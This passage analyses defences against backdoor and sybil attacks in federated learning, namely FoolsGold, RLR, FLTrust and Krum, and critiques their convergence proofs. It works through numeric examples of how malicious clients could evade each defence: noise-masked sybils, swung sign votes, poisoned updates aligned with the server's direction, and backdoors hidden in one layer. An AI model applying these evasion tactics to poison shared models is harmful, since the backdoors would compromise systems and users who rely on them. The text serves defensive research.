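The result can be much worse if the honest clients are similar. Suppose nine honest clients have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and one malicious client sends updates at right angles to all of theirs. The attacker's α is 1, while the honest clients' α is 0.1, which the logit function turns into a weight of 0. The server therefore applies only the malicious update. Multi-Krum with f = 1 would have discarded only the malicious client.

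This example assumes that the attacker can insert its backdoor while differing strongly from honest clients. An attacker who also trains on ordinary data to preserve accuracy will resemble them to some extent. But the attacker does not have to be completely different from them. If the honest clients' similarity is 0.9, they still lose all their weight when the attacker's highest similarity after pardoning is 0.7.

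Fung and colleagues acknowledge that FoolsGold does not stop a lone attacker and suggest combining it with a defence such as Multi-Krum with f = 1. This reintroduces both an assumption about how many attackers act alone and Multi-Krum's difficulty with non-IID data, although the server would discard only one client per round.

### Honest clients with similar data

FoolsGold cannot distinguish two sybils from two honest clients with nearly the same data. Suppose two hospitals treat similar patients and their updates have a similarity of 0.8, while every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. The hospitals are each other's closest match, so the server does not pardon them. Their rescaled value is 0.22, and both lose all their weight. If only these hospitals have data on a rare disease, the model will not learn about it.

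The problem is less severe when all clients are equally similar, because rescaling then restores everyone's weight. It is worst when some honest clients have similar data and others do not.

Fung and colleagues argue that honest clients remain distinguishable even with IID data, because random batches make their updates differ. In their tests with five sybils, FoolsGold stopped the attack even when the data was IID. But the history is designed to average out such differences. Like sybils, honest clients with IID data share a goal, in their case improving the main task, so their histories should also become more similar over time. Fung and colleagues left the history out of most of their experiments and tested its effect separately, so their results with IID data are weaker evidence for the full algorithm.

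### Sybils that look different

An attacker can also make sybils less similar by adding noise to their updates. Weighting by indicative parameters counters noise on irrelevant parameters, but sybils can add noise to important ones too. In the earlier example, two sybils sent (1, 2) and (1, −2). If the second parameter is important, the server includes it in the comparison and finds a similarity of −0.6. The noise still cancels when the server adds the updates, as long as both sybils take part in the round and have the same weight.

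An attacker with more sybils can add further pairs of opposite noise vectors, each pair at right angles to the others. If the noise is r times as long as the attack, two sybils from different pairs have a similarity of 1 / (1 + r²). Noise only 1.3 times as long as the attack reduces this to about 0.37, which is low enough for the sybils to get full weight even when some other client has a similarity of 0.

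FoolsGold's history of past updates does not help it detect sybils that each reuse the same noise every round. Fresh random noise would partly cancel when those updates are summed, but repeated noise accumulates as fast as the attack does. The attacker's main difficulty is that servers usually select clients at random. If the server picks only one sybil from a pair, nothing cancels its noise, which may damage the model and draw attention to the attack.

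Sybils can also differ without adding noise. An attacker can give them different fragments of a trigger, or have them send similar changes to the earlier layers of a deep network but different changes to the output layer, the only part FoolsGold compares. Whether such an attack succeeds depends on how much of the backdoor the sybils can install without making similar changes to the output layer.

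### No limit on length

Fung and colleagues left scaling attacks to other defences, so FoolsGold doesn't limit the length of an update from a client with full weight. If the server adds the weighted updates without dividing by their number, as in the published formula, the attacker may not need to scale. An update of (3, −4) with full weight then moves the model by (3, −4), however many clients take part.

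Long updates can also distort the history. Suppose two sybils first send opposite noise vectors of length 100, then the same attack update of length 1 in every later round. In the first round their similarity is −1, so both have full weight and the noise cancels. The noise remains in their histories and keeps their similarity negative until they have sent 100 attack updates each. The server could prevent this by clipping the norm of each update before adding it to the history. With a limit of 1, the noise would be no longer than a single attack update, and the sybils' similarity would reach 0.6 after two attack updates and 0.8 after three.

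## RLR: reversing the step where clients disagree on the sign

FoolsGold gives each client one weight for its whole update. With RLR, the server instead makes a separate decision for each parameter, based on how many clients' updates would raise it and how many would lower it.

### Majority vote in signSGD

The idea comes from *signSGD* (Bernstein, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a method for saving bandwidth when training a model across many machines. Each machine sends only the sign of each entry of its gradient, which takes one bit instead of the usual 32. For each parameter, the server counts the signs and sends back the majority sign. Every machine then moves the parameter by the same fixed amount in the direction set by that sign.

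Later that year, Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) argued in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* that the vote also protects against faulty machines. A machine that sends an enormous gradient can ruin an average, but in a vote it counts only once. They proved that training converges if fewer than half of the machines are adversarial. In one experiment, an image classifier still learned when three of seven machines inverted all their signs.

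Bernstein and colleagues had network errors in mind rather than backdoors, and their proof covers only what they call blind adversaries. These can multiply the entries of their own gradients by any numbers, but must choose the numbers before seeing the gradients. A blind adversary can invert or scramble the signs of its gradient, but it cannot train on mislabelled images and send the result.

Majority vote also accepts the narrowest majority. If eight honest clients split four to four on a parameter, one malicious client decides which way it moves, and the step is as large as if all nine had agreed. Ozdayi and colleagues found that plain majority vote let backdoors through, so they require a wider majority.

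### The rule

For each parameter j, the server adds up the signs of the clients' entries, counting a positive entry as +1, a negative one as −1 and zero as 0:

Vⱼ = sgn(Δ₁ⱼ) + sgn(Δ₂ⱼ) + … + sgn(Δₘⱼ)

It then compares the size of this net vote with the learning threshold θ to set the learning rate for that parameter:

ηⱼ = η if |Vⱼ| ≥ θ, and −η otherwise

Finally, it averages the clients' entries for the parameter as in FedAvg, multiplies the average by ηⱼ and adds the result to the global model.

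Clients send full updates, unlike in signSGD, and the average determines the size and direction of the step. The server uses the vote only to choose between that step and its reverse. Because RLR changes only the learning rate, the server can combine it with norm clipping, noise, or another aggregation rule such as the coordinate-wise median.

### Why the server reverses the step

Ozdayi and colleagues conjecture that honest clients pull the model towards parameters that work well on the main task, while malicious clients pull it towards parameters that work well on both the main task and the backdoor. If these are different points, the two groups should push at least some parameters in opposite directions. The server can detect where clients disagree without knowing which ones are malicious.

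Suppose five honest clients send +0.1 for a parameter, four send −0.1, and one malicious client sends +1. The honest entries almost cancel, so the average of +0.11 comes mainly from the attacker. With θ = 4 and η = 1, the six positive and four negative signs sum to 2, which is below the threshold, so the server reverses the step and moves the parameter by −0.11.

The server could also leave such a parameter alone. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues had already suggested that the server send back zero if too many machines disagree or abstain. Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks*, set the step to zero where too few signs agree. Skipping the step stops the attacker from making further progress on that parameter, while reversing it can also undo earlier progress. When each client takes a single step of gradient descent, its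 update is the negative of its gradient, so a reversed step increases the clients' average loss instead of reducing it. Where the malicious clients dominate the average, this weakens the backdoor. Ozdayi and colleagues removed an existing backdoor by switching RLR on near the end of training.

The drawback is that honest clients can disagree without any attack. Skipping then wastes a step, whereas reversing it makes the model worse.

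### Ten clients and a threshold of 4

Suppose ten clients all send entries of size 0.1, with either sign, and η = 1.

| Vote | Net vote | Average | Step with θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 8 to 2 | 6 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 7 to 3 | 4 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| 6 to 4 | 2 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| 5 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ten clients and a threshold of 4, the server keeps the step's direction after a vote of 8 to 2 and reverses it after a vote of 6 to 4. If no entry is zero, the net vote is always even, so a threshold of 3 would have the same effect.

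One malicious client can decide a close vote. Suppose nine honest clients split 6 to 3 for raising a parameter, again with entries of size 0.1. Their net vote of 3 is below the threshold. If the malicious client sends +0.01, the vote becomes 7 to 3, which meets the threshold, and the parameter moves by +0.031. If it sends −0.01, the vote becomes 6 to 4, which misses the threshold, so the server reverses the average of +0.029 and moves the parameter by −0.029.

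The parameter therefore moves in the attacker's direction either way, and almost all of the movement comes from the honest clients' updates. Clipping does not help because the malicious entry is tiny. If the honest signs were random, with positive and negative equally likely, the nine clients would split 6 to 3 one way or the other on about a third of the parameters. This does not show that such small movements are enough to install a backdoor, since the attacker has no such control over the other parameters.

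### Choosing the threshold

Ozdayi and colleagues give the possible range for the threshold as f + 1 to n − f, where n is the number of clients in a round and f is the number of those that are malicious. With ten clients, one of them malicious, the range is 2 to 9. The range depends on the clients in the current round, so it varies when the server selects clients at random.

The lower limit on θ ensures that malicious clients cannot reach the threshold alone. For example, if the trigger is a white pixel in a corner that is always black in ordinary images, and black has the value 0, honest clients send zero for the first-layer parameters attached to that pixel. Only the malicious clients vote on these parameters. Their net vote is f, so the server reverses the step if θ is at least f + 1.

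The threshold's upper limit is the net vote when all honest clients agree and the malicious clients abstain. With a higher threshold, the server would reverse the step even in this case.

Within the range, a higher threshold makes it harder for malicious clients to pass a vote but also reverses more honest steps. Suppose all ten clients are honest, and each has an 80% chance of sending the sign that improves the model. If all entries are the same size, the effect of the threshold is as follows:

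| Threshold | Vote needed | Steps reversed | Average progress compared with FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 to 3 | 12% | 94% |
| 6 | 8 to 2 | 32% | 68% |
| 8 | 9 to 1 | 62% | 7% |
| 10 | 10 to 0 | 89% | −64% |

With a threshold of 8, training almost stops, and with 10 it goes backwards. The convergence theorem of Ozdayi and colleagues assumes that the server reverses fewer than a quarter of the steps, and here only the threshold of 4 meets that condition. They give no formula for θ and chose their values by trading off backdoor prevention against accuracy.

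### The vote does not limit size

Suppose nine clients send +1 for a parameter and one malicious client sends −100. The signs sum to 8, so with θ = 4 the server takes the normal step. But the average update is (9 − 100) / 10 = −9.1, so the parameter moves down, in the malicious client's direction. Under signSGD's majority vote, it would have moved up.

RLR therefore needs norm clipping to counter scaled updates. If the model had only this parameter and the clipping limit were 1, the server would shrink −100 to −1 and the average would be +0.8. Ozdayi and colleagues see the two defences as complementary. They argue that an attacker who relabels images without adding a trigger has to scale its update, which clipping counters, but an attacker who uses a trigger doesn't have to.

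However, clipping limits the length of the whole update, not the size of each entry. In a model with a million parameters, an honest update of length 5 spread evenly across them has entries of size 0.005. A malicious client can send an update of the same length that changes only 100 parameters, by 0.5 each. If nine honest clients send +0.005 for one of these parameters and the malicious client sends −0.5, the vote still passes by 9 to 1, but the average is about −0.046, so the parameter moves in the attacker's direction. This works only if changing a few parameters is enough for the backdoor.

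Limiting outliers on each parameter would close this gap. Wang, Koyejo and colleagues point out that an outlier can distort the average even when most signs agree, so they combine their sign test with a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. In the example, trimming removes the −0.5 and one of the honest entries, leaving an average of +0.005. Combining RLR with the median would give the same result here.

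### Too many malicious clients in a round

If all f malicious clients vote the same way, they reach the threshold θ with a net honest vote of θ − f in their favour. With ten clients, three of them malicious, and a threshold of 4, they need four of the seven honest clients to vote with them. If each honest sign were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least four would do so half of the time. A threshold of f + 1 therefore protects parameters on which honest clients are neutral or opposed, but not those on which they lean slightly towards the attacker.

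Malicious clients can also vote against the honest ones to make the server reverse useful steps. If the honest clients are unanimous and all the malicious clients oppose them, the net vote is (n − f) − f = n − 2f. The server then keeps the honest step only if θ is at most n − 2f, a stricter limit than the n − f given by Ozdayi and colleagues. θ can meet both this limit and the lower limit of f + 1 only if n is at least 3f + 1, so fewer than a third of the clients in the round may be malicious.

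In one RLR experiment, 16 of 40 clients were malicious and the threshold was 20. If all 16 had opposed a unanimous honest vote, the net vote would have been only 24 − 16 = 8, so the attacker could have made the server reverse any honest step. The malicious clients did not try this. They trained normally on partly poisoned data, so they presumably agreed with the honest clients on many parameters.

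Tabassum and Wu (2026), in *STAR-FL*, say that methods such as RLR typically work only when there are very few malicious clients. Their server first removes suspicious clients and then applies RLR's sign rule to the rest. In their tests, the server selected ten of 20 clients per round, and the net vote had to exceed a threshold of 3 or 4. A fixed threshold becomes stricter as the filter removes more clients. If only five are left and the net vote must exceed 3, all five must agree on the sign.

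### Agreement between backdoor and honest signs

RLR gives no protection on parameters that the attacker and the honest clients move in the same direction. If seven of nine honest clients raise a parameter and a malicious client raises it too, RLR applies the malicious client's whole contribution, up to any limit on size. An attacker could exploit this by training a copy of the model on clean data to predict the honest signs, then planting the backdoor using only changes that match those signs.

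Ozdayi and colleagues expect that an attacker who moves closer to the honest clients' goal will weaken its own attack. This is plausible, but it depends on the model having no good backdoor solution in the directions honest clients already favour. A network with millions of parameters may have many ways to represent the same backdoor.

They also consider an attacker who trains to weaken the backdoor, hoping that the server will reverse the result. This fails on parameters where the honest clients agree, because the server takes the normal step there and the inverted entries work against the attacker. But an attacker could invert only the entries where it expects the vote to fail, though predicting these is difficult. In the earlier example, where the honest clients split 5 to 4, the malicious client sent +1 and the parameter moved by −0.11. If the client sends −1 instead, the vote is 5 to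 5, the average is −0.09, and the server moves the parameter by +0.09, as the attacker wanted.

### Disagreement among honest clients

The signs of honest clients' updates become less reliable as training progresses, even with IID data, because the gradients shrink while the random differences between batches remain. Bernstein and colleagues found that after about 40 passes through the data, every parameter's gradient in an image classifier was smaller than about 1.15 standard deviations of its noise. A client that trains on many batches before sending its update averages out some of this noise. But if the signs of ten honest clients were no better than coin tosses, a server with a threshold of 4 would reverse 66% of the steps.

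With non-IID data, clients disagree even without noise. *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three clients whose best values for a parameter are 1, 2 and 10. The average loss is lowest at the mean, about 4.33, but majority vote settles at the median, 2.

RLR does worse in this example. With a threshold of 3, all three clients must agree on the sign. If the parameter starts at 0, all three updates raise it until it reaches 1. Above 1, the first client's update points down, so the signs no longer agree and the server reverses the average step, which pushes the parameter back towards 1. If the parameter starts at 5, the average step points down towards 4.33, so the server pushes it up to 10. A server that skipped disputed steps would have left it at 5. In both cases, the parameter ends up near one of the extremes under RLR, although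 no client is malicious.

Clients with rare data lose the most. Take again the case in which seven honest clients each change a different parameter and three sybils all change an eighth. Each honest client's parameter has a net vote of 1, and the sybils' parameter has a net vote of 3. With a threshold of 4, the server reverses all these steps, which blocks the backdoor but also moves the model away from what the honest clients have learned. With a threshold of 3, the server would keep the sybils' step and still reverse the honest clients' steps.

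## FLTrust: comparing clients with an update the server trusts

Krum, FoolsGold and RLR all evaluate a client's update by comparing it with other clients' updates. Cao and colleagues argue that this gives the server no basis for trusting an update, because any of the clients could be malicious.

Suppose five of ten clients raise a parameter and five lower it. The server would receive the same ten updates whichever group was malicious, so no rule that uses only these updates can identify the honest group. The argument is weaker when most clients are honest and send similar updates, because the server can then follow the majority, as FLAME does.

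In FLTrust, the server collects a small clean dataset and trains on it in every round, as a client would, to produce its own update. It then weights each client by how closely the client's update matches the direction of the server's update. Some of the same researchers had earlier used such a dataset to remove suspicious updates altogether, but this was ineffective in many cases.

### The root dataset and the server's update

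Cao and colleagues call the server's data the root dataset. About 100 examples are enough in their experiments, so the operator can have people label them by hand. The examples must be free of poisoning. If an insider plants backdoor images among them, the server will give more weight to clients whose updates agree with a poisoned one.

A hundred examples are too few to train a good model, so the server uses them only to estimate a good direction for the next step. In each round it sends the current model wₜ to the selected clients and trains its own copy on the root dataset, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps as the clients. The server's update Δ₀ is the trained copy's parameters minus wₜ.

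The settings have to match because the server uses the length of Δ₀ as well as its direction. If the server trained for more steps than the clients, Δ₀ would usually be longer than their updates, and the server would stretch every update to the length of Δ₀.

### Trust scores

For each client i, the server computes the cosine similarity cᵢ between the client's update and its own, and replaces negative values with zero. The result is the client's trust score:

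Tᵢ = max(0, cᵢ)

An update has a score of 1 if it points in the same direction as the server's, and 0 if the angle between them is 90 degrees or more.

Without the cut-off at zero, a client with a negative cosine similarity would get a negative weight, and the server would apply the reverse of its update. An attacker could exploit this by sending the opposite of the update it wants applied. Negative scores would also reduce the total that the server divides by, making the step longer.

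A client's score depends only on its own update and the server's. Adding sybils therefore doesn't change the other clients' scores, although it changes how the total weight is divided. The server doesn't need the number of malicious clients or a record of past updates.

### Rescaling and averaging

The server next gives every client's update the same length as its own:

rescaled Δᵢ = (‖Δ₀‖ / ‖Δᵢ‖) · Δᵢ

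This removes the advantage of a scaling attack, and the server doesn't have to choose a clipping limit.

Unlike clipping, this rescaling also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues reason that short updates are more likely to come from honest clients, since an attacker wants a large effect. Suppose an honest client sends an update of length 0.1, a malicious client sends one of length 1, and both have the same trust score. If the server only shortened updates longer than 1, the malicious client would have ten times as much influence. Rescaling both updates to the same length gives the two clients equal influence. But an honest client may send a short update because the model already fits its data. Much of that update may be noise, which the server then amplifies.

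Finally, the server averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and applies the result:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · (T₁ · rescaled Δ₁ + … + Tₘ · rescaled Δₘ) / (T₁ + … + Tₘ)

The number of training examples plays no part in this formula, so a client cannot gain weight by copying its own data.

The server leaves its own update out of the average. That update would always have a score of 1, although it comes from a small dataset that may not represent the clients' data. In *Federated Art Chase*, honest clients' scores averaged about 0.4, so the server's update would have counted as much as those of two or three honest clients.

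### Three clients in two dimensions

Suppose the server's update is (1, 0) and η = 1. An honest client sends (0.8, 0.6), one malicious client sends (−3, 4), and another sends (6, −8).

| Client | Length | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | 57% |
| Malicious, (−3, 4) | 5 | −0.6 | 0 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0% |
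| Malicious, (6, −8) | 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) | 43% |

The weighted sum is 0.8 · (0.8, 0.6) + 0.6 · (0.6, −0.8) = (1, 0). Dividing by the total score of 1.4 gives about (0.71, 0).

Each part of the rule affects the result. A plain average of the three updates would be about (1.27, −1.13). With trust scores but no rescaling, the second attacker's long update would dominate, giving about (3.03, −3.09). With rescaling but negative scores allowed, the result would be (1.7, −0.6), which is longer than any of the rescaled updates.

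But the second attacker still has 43% of the weight and cancels the honest client's second component, which could be what that client learned from data the server doesn't have. The model now moves only in the direction the server could already compute from its root dataset.

The rule does put two firm limits on the step. The step is never longer than η times the server's update, because the updates being averaged all have the same length as the server's. As long as at least one client has a positive score, the step has a positive component in the server's direction, because every update in the average does. An attacker therefore cannot make the step go against the direction estimated from the root dataset. The attacker can still influence the step in every direction at right angles to that one, and a model with a million parameters has 999,999 independent directions of this kind.

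### Poisoned updates that agree with the server

In the ten-client example, the updates of the seven honest clients are at right angles to each other and to the one that the three sybils share. All the updates, including the server's, have length 1. If the root dataset covers all the honest clients' data equally, so that the server's update points towards the honest average, each honest client has a trust score of 1/√7, or about 0.38, and each sybil has a score of 0. FLTrust therefore removes only the three sybils.

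The sybils can avoid this by including part of the server's direction in their updates. Suppose each sends an update with a component of 0.6 in that direction and 0.8 towards the backdoor. Each update then scores 0.6, higher than any honest client's. Together the sybils hold about 40% of the weight and move the model 0.32 towards the backdoor, compared with 0.30 for the original sybils under plain averaging.

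This only slightly limits the attacker. If the server's update has length 1, a malicious client with score T contributes a component of length T · √(1 − T²) at right angles to the server's update, before the server divides by the total score. This length is 0.48 for a score of 0.6 and peaks at 0.50 for a score of about 0.71, when the two updates are 45 degrees apart. It is only 0.20 for a score of 0.2, when the client's update is barely aligned with the server's.

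To do this, the attacker has to estimate the server's direction without seeing the root dataset. It can train on its own clean data, but the honest clients' scores of about 0.4 in *Federated Art Chase* suggest that one client's estimate would be rough. Several malicious clients could improve the estimate by averaging their clean updates. Cao and colleagues tested a stronger attacker that knows the server's update exactly, but that attacker tried to reduce accuracy rather than insert a backdoor.

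A backdoor can also hide in a small part of the model, because the cosine similarity is computed over all parameters at once. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) gives the example of a backdoor in a single layer. Suppose that layer contributes 4% of an honest update's squared length and 4% of its dot product with the server's update. If the attacker replaces the layer's part of the update with a backdoor vector of the same length, orthogonal to the server's part, the trust score falls only from 0.40 to 0.384. Whether one layer is enough depends on the model and the backdoor. FLTrust did weaken the backdoors in most of that paper's experiments.

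### Low scores for everyone

FLTrust divides by the total score, so only the ratios between scores matter. In the two-dimensional example, the honest client scored 0.8 and the second attacker 0.6. If they had scored 0.08 and 0.06, the attacker would still get 43% of the weight, and the server would still rescale both updates to the length of its own. A round in which no client agrees well with the server can therefore change the model about as much as any other round.

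*Federated Art Chase* reports scores from an experiment in which ten clients trained only the output layer of a model that recognises sketches. Honest clients averaged between 0.38 and 0.43, and malicious clients between 0.16 and 0.29. No client scored zero in any round, so FLTrust never excluded anyone. When half of the clients carried out a backdoor attack, FLTrust reduced their combined weight from 50.1% to 26.6%.

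This was enough to lower the attack success rate from 31.3% to 4.0%, although the rate was still rising slowly when training stopped after 50 rounds. *Federated Art Chase* attributes part of the effect to rescaling, because the weight fell by much less than the success rate. When all ten clients were malicious, their average score was 0.25, about as high as with fewer attackers, because 80% of each client's data was clean. But with no honest clients, they held all the weight.

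If every score is zero, the published formula divides by zero. In *Federated Art Chase*, the server applies its own update in that case. The applied update can still change abruptly, since a single client with a score of 0.001 would determine the whole step if all the others scored zero.

Including the server's update in the average would remove the jump. With client scores of 0.08 and 0.06, the server's update would get 88% of the weight and the attacker's would get only 5%. But honest clients would also lose influence in ordinary rounds, which is why Cao and colleagues left the server's update out.

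### Data that the server does not have

An honest client whose data are missing from the root dataset can look like an attacker. Suppose the root dataset in the ten-client example covers only six of the seven honest clients. Those six each have a trust score of 1/√6, or about 0.41. The seventh has a score of 0, the same as the original sybils, so the model learns nothing from that client in any round.

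The cosine similarity can even be negative. *Federated Art Chase* shows that a gradient step can raise the output layer's bias for a class (the constant added to that class's score) only if the class occurs in the training batch. If the root dataset has no images of the digit 7, the server's training lowers the bias for 7 at every step, while a client with only 7s raises it.

The missing data need not be a whole class. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) points out that an unrepresentative root dataset can give honest clients low scores while letting malicious updates through. Its experiment trained a classifier on wildlife photographs from a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland, with ten clients for each. FedAvg was more accurate than FLTrust both without an attack and under two untargeted attacks, one of which reduced FLTrust's accuracy from 63.8% to 43.0%. The experiment ran for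 only 200 rounds and included no backdoor, so it mainly illustrates how much using FLTrust can reduce accuracy when clients differ strongly.

Rassou and Gonzalez address this problem by dividing clients into groups with similar data, running FLTrust within each group using a separate root dataset, and combining the groups' updates. This requires knowing which clients belong in each group and collecting more root data. When they split one root dataset of 100 digit images among ten groups, accuracy without an attack was 78.8%, compared with 96.3% when each group had 100 images. If the server combines the groups' updates with FedAvg, an attacker who controls a whole group also controls that group's share of the final average.

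*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the server turn clients' updates towards the direction of its own update. This can keep part of what an unusual honest client has learned, but a skewed root dataset would turn every client's update the wrong way.

Choosing representative examples is hard when the server cannot see the clients' data. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) say in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* that it is often impractical to assume a server has clean data from the clients' distribution. The objection carries some weight because Minghong Fang, the first author, was also joint first author of FLTrust.

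The root dataset also limits how fast the model can learn something new from clients. Once the model fits the root examples well, the server's update becomes short, and the server shortens every client's update to the same length. This slows learning for clients whose data the model still classifies poorly.

### Triggers that the root dataset does not contain

Even a perfectly representative root dataset contains no examples of the attacker's trigger. If the trigger is again a white pixel in a corner that is otherwise always black, the server's update, like an honest client's, is zero for the first-layer parameters attached to that pixel. A malicious client's changes to those parameters therefore add nothing to the dot product with the server's update. They only make the client's update longer, which lowers its cosine similarity.

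The trust score therefore measures how much of an update serves the ordinary task, but not what the rest does. A malicious client could train normally and add a backdoor component of this kind, equal in length to the rest of its update and at right angles to it. Its score would then fall from 0.40 to 0.28, which would give it 7% of the weight alongside nine honest clients that score 0.40. If the ordinary part of its update is as long as the server's update, the model moves about half as far towards the backdoor as under plain averaging, whereas RLR could have reversed this step.

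*When Does Trust Help?* tested how much knowing the trigger would help RepGuard, a related defence that scores clients partly by how their models process clean root examples. When the server also added the attacker's exact trigger to those examples and penalised models whose answers changed, the attack success rate fell from 0.49 to 0.12. A real server would not normally know the trigger.

A backdoor based on something that appears in ordinary photographs, such as a green car, is a partial exception. If the root dataset includes correctly labelled green cars, the server's update will tend to oppose a backdoor that makes the model classify them as birds. But a random sample of 100 photographs may not include any green cars.

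## What the mathematical guarantees cover

Only a proof can show that no attack of a certain kind succeeds. Krum, FoolsGold, RLR and FLTrust each have a convergence theorem published by their designers. Convergence means that training approaches a model with a low loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The proofs use the gradient to track this. The gradient is the vector of the loss's slopes in each parameter, and it is zero at a minimum.

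A low loss doesn't rule out a backdoor, and neither does high accuracy. A convergence theorem would limit backdoors only if it also guaranteed that the parameters stay close to those of a clean model.

### Krum: a guarantee that ends near the minimum

Blanchard and colleagues assume that every honest client sends an independent estimate of the true gradient g, and that these estimates are right on average. Let σ be the typical length of an estimate's error. Krum's guarantee has two conditions:

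n > 2f + 2

c(n, f) · σ < ‖g‖

The factor c depends only on the number of clients and the assumed number of malicious ones:

c(n, f) = √(2 · (n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)))

Under these conditions, the vector that Krum selects is on average within c(n, f) · σ of g, whatever the malicious clients send. Because this distance is shorter than g, the average step is still in a direction that reduces the loss.

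The second condition is hard to meet. With ten clients and f = 3, c is about 9.1, so the error in an honest estimate must be less than 11% of the gradient's length. Clients can reduce the error with larger batches, since it shrinks with the square root of the batch size. If the gradient from a single example has an error as long as g, each client needs a batch of more than 83 examples. If g then shrinks to a tenth of its length and the single-example error stays the same, each client needs more than 8,300. With 100 clients and f = 10, the error must stay below 4.8%. More honest clients ought to make training safer, so the size of c may partly reflect the method of proof. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether c can be smaller.

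Blanchard and colleagues also prove that the gradient converges to zero if the loss is smooth, the learning rate decreases suitably and the loss surface slopes inwards far from the origin. But this proof needs the noise condition to hold everywhere, and near a minimum g approaches zero while the noise usually doesn't. They therefore interpret the result more modestly, as showing that training reaches a region where ‖g‖ is at most c(n, f) · σ and the loss is almost flat. Inside that region, malicious clients can use the noise to influence which update Krum selects.

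This gap is serious for backdoors because attackers do best near the end of training, and a clean model and a backdoored one can both lie in the flat region. The guarantee also allows the average step to contain a backdoor component earlier in training. If c(n, f) · σ is half the length of g, that component may be half as long as g in every round.

With non-IID data, honest clients' gradients have different averages, so the theorem doesn't apply at all.

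### FoolsGold: convergence if the sybils are already separated

In an appendix, Fung and colleagues claim that FoolsGold converges at a rate of O(1/T²) over T rounds. They argue that if the sybils' weights go to 0 and the honest clients' weights go to 1, training proceeds as if only the honest clients took part, so known results for ordinary training apply.

The weights behave this way if the similarities between clients meet two conditions:

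- each sybil's highest similarity, after pardoning, is above 1 − e^(−κ/2) / (1 + e^(−κ/2));
- each honest client's highest similarity is below 1 − e^(κ/2) / (1 + e^(κ/2)).

With κ = 1, these limits are about 0.62 and 0.38. (The appendix text says the sybils' similarity must be below the first limit, but according to the formula and the argument it must be above.) The limits do not account for rescaling, which can give sybils full weight at a similarity of 0.7, as in the earlier example with similar honest clients.

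Fung and colleagues derive the first condition from the sybils' shared goal. They argue that each sybil's history should approach the same vector, apart from an error caused by the honest clients, but they don't bound this error. Their derivation assumes that sybils don't try to look different, for example by repeating opposite noise in every round. The second condition is an assumption about the honest clients' data, and two hospitals with similar patients would violate it.

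The stated rate is also doubtful, because training on random batches generally converges no faster than 1/T, even when the loss has a simple bowl shape.

If both conditions held, the sybils would eventually have no influence, so the result would matter for backdoors. But the appendix assumes the separation that FoolsGold is supposed to achieve and doesn't cover a lone attacker.

### RLR: convergence if the server rarely reverses a step

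Ozdayi and colleagues analyse RLR with one gradient step per client in each round. Let F be the average of all clients' losses and F* its lowest value. They assume that:

- in every round, the probability of reversing the step is at most p₀ for each parameter, with p₀ < 0.25;
- each client's gradient changes by at most L times the distance between two models;
- the noise in each client's gradient is independent, has a variance of at most σ² and has a roughly symmetric, single-peaked distribution;
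- the clients' parameter vectors have an expected length below M.

The average squared gradient over T rounds is then at most

2(F(w₀) − F*) / (ηT) + L²M² + Lησ² / n

The first term disappears as training continues, and a smaller learning rate or more clients reduce the third. The middle term, L²M², stays the same however long training lasts.

That constant is large. If all the models and a minimum of F have parameter vectors no longer than M, every model is within 2M of that minimum, so its squared gradient norm is at most 4L²M² even without training. In the long run, the theorem improves on this bound by at most a factor of four. A tighter proof could probably remove the constant, because it comes from differences between the clients' models, and there are none when every client computes its gradient at the same global model.

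The limit of 0.25 comes from a step in the proof that requires 1 − 4p₀ − Lη ≥ 0. For this to hold, the learning rate can be at most (1 − 4p₀)/L, but the theorem allows up to (1 − p₀)/L. The written proof covers only rounds in which the server reverses every parameter or none. Ozdayi and colleagues state that the mixed case, which is normal for RLR, works the same way.

The limit on RLR's reversals is considered reasonable if attackers are a minority and honest clients agree often enough. Late in training, the limit may not hold even without an attack, because the signs of honest clients' updates become close to random.

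The theorem has two deeper problems as evidence about backdoors. First, F includes the malicious clients' losses. If one client in ten trains on backdoored images, its loss makes up a tenth of F, so a model that learns the backdoor without losing accuracy elsewhere has a lower F than a clean one. Second, the theorem excludes the cases in which RLR works best. When only malicious clients vote on the parameters attached to a trigger pixel, a correctly set threshold reverses every step on those parameters. The probability of reversal is then 1, but the theorem requires it to be below 0.25.

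### FLTrust: a bound on distance from the best model

Cao and colleagues bound the distance between the global model and w*, the best model for clean data. Such a bound could limit backdoors. In a linear classifier, for example, moving the parameters by a distance r changes an input's score by at most r times the input's length. If r is small enough, adding a trigger has nearly the same effect as it would on the clean model.

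Their theorem allows any number of malicious clients. It assumes that:

- the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least some amount μ > 0 in every direction and so has a single minimum;
- the gradient changes by at most L times the distance between two models;
- the noise in the gradient rarely takes extreme values;
- the clients' data and the root dataset are independent samples from one distribution;
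- each client takes one gradient step per round.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance after t rounds is then at most

‖wₜ − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ · ‖w₀ − w*‖ + 12ηΔ₁ / ρ

where ρ = 1 − (√(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24ηΔ₂ + 2ηL). If ρ is between 0 and 1, the first term shrinks to zero and the model ends up within 12ηΔ₁/ρ of w*.

Neural networks are not strongly convex, and non-IID data violate the assumption of one distribution. Even where the assumptions hold, the error term is very large for a model of realistic size. Δ₁ reflects how poorly a small root dataset estimates the gradient:

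Δ₁ = σ₁ · √(2 / |D₀|) · √(d · ln 6 + ln(3/δ))

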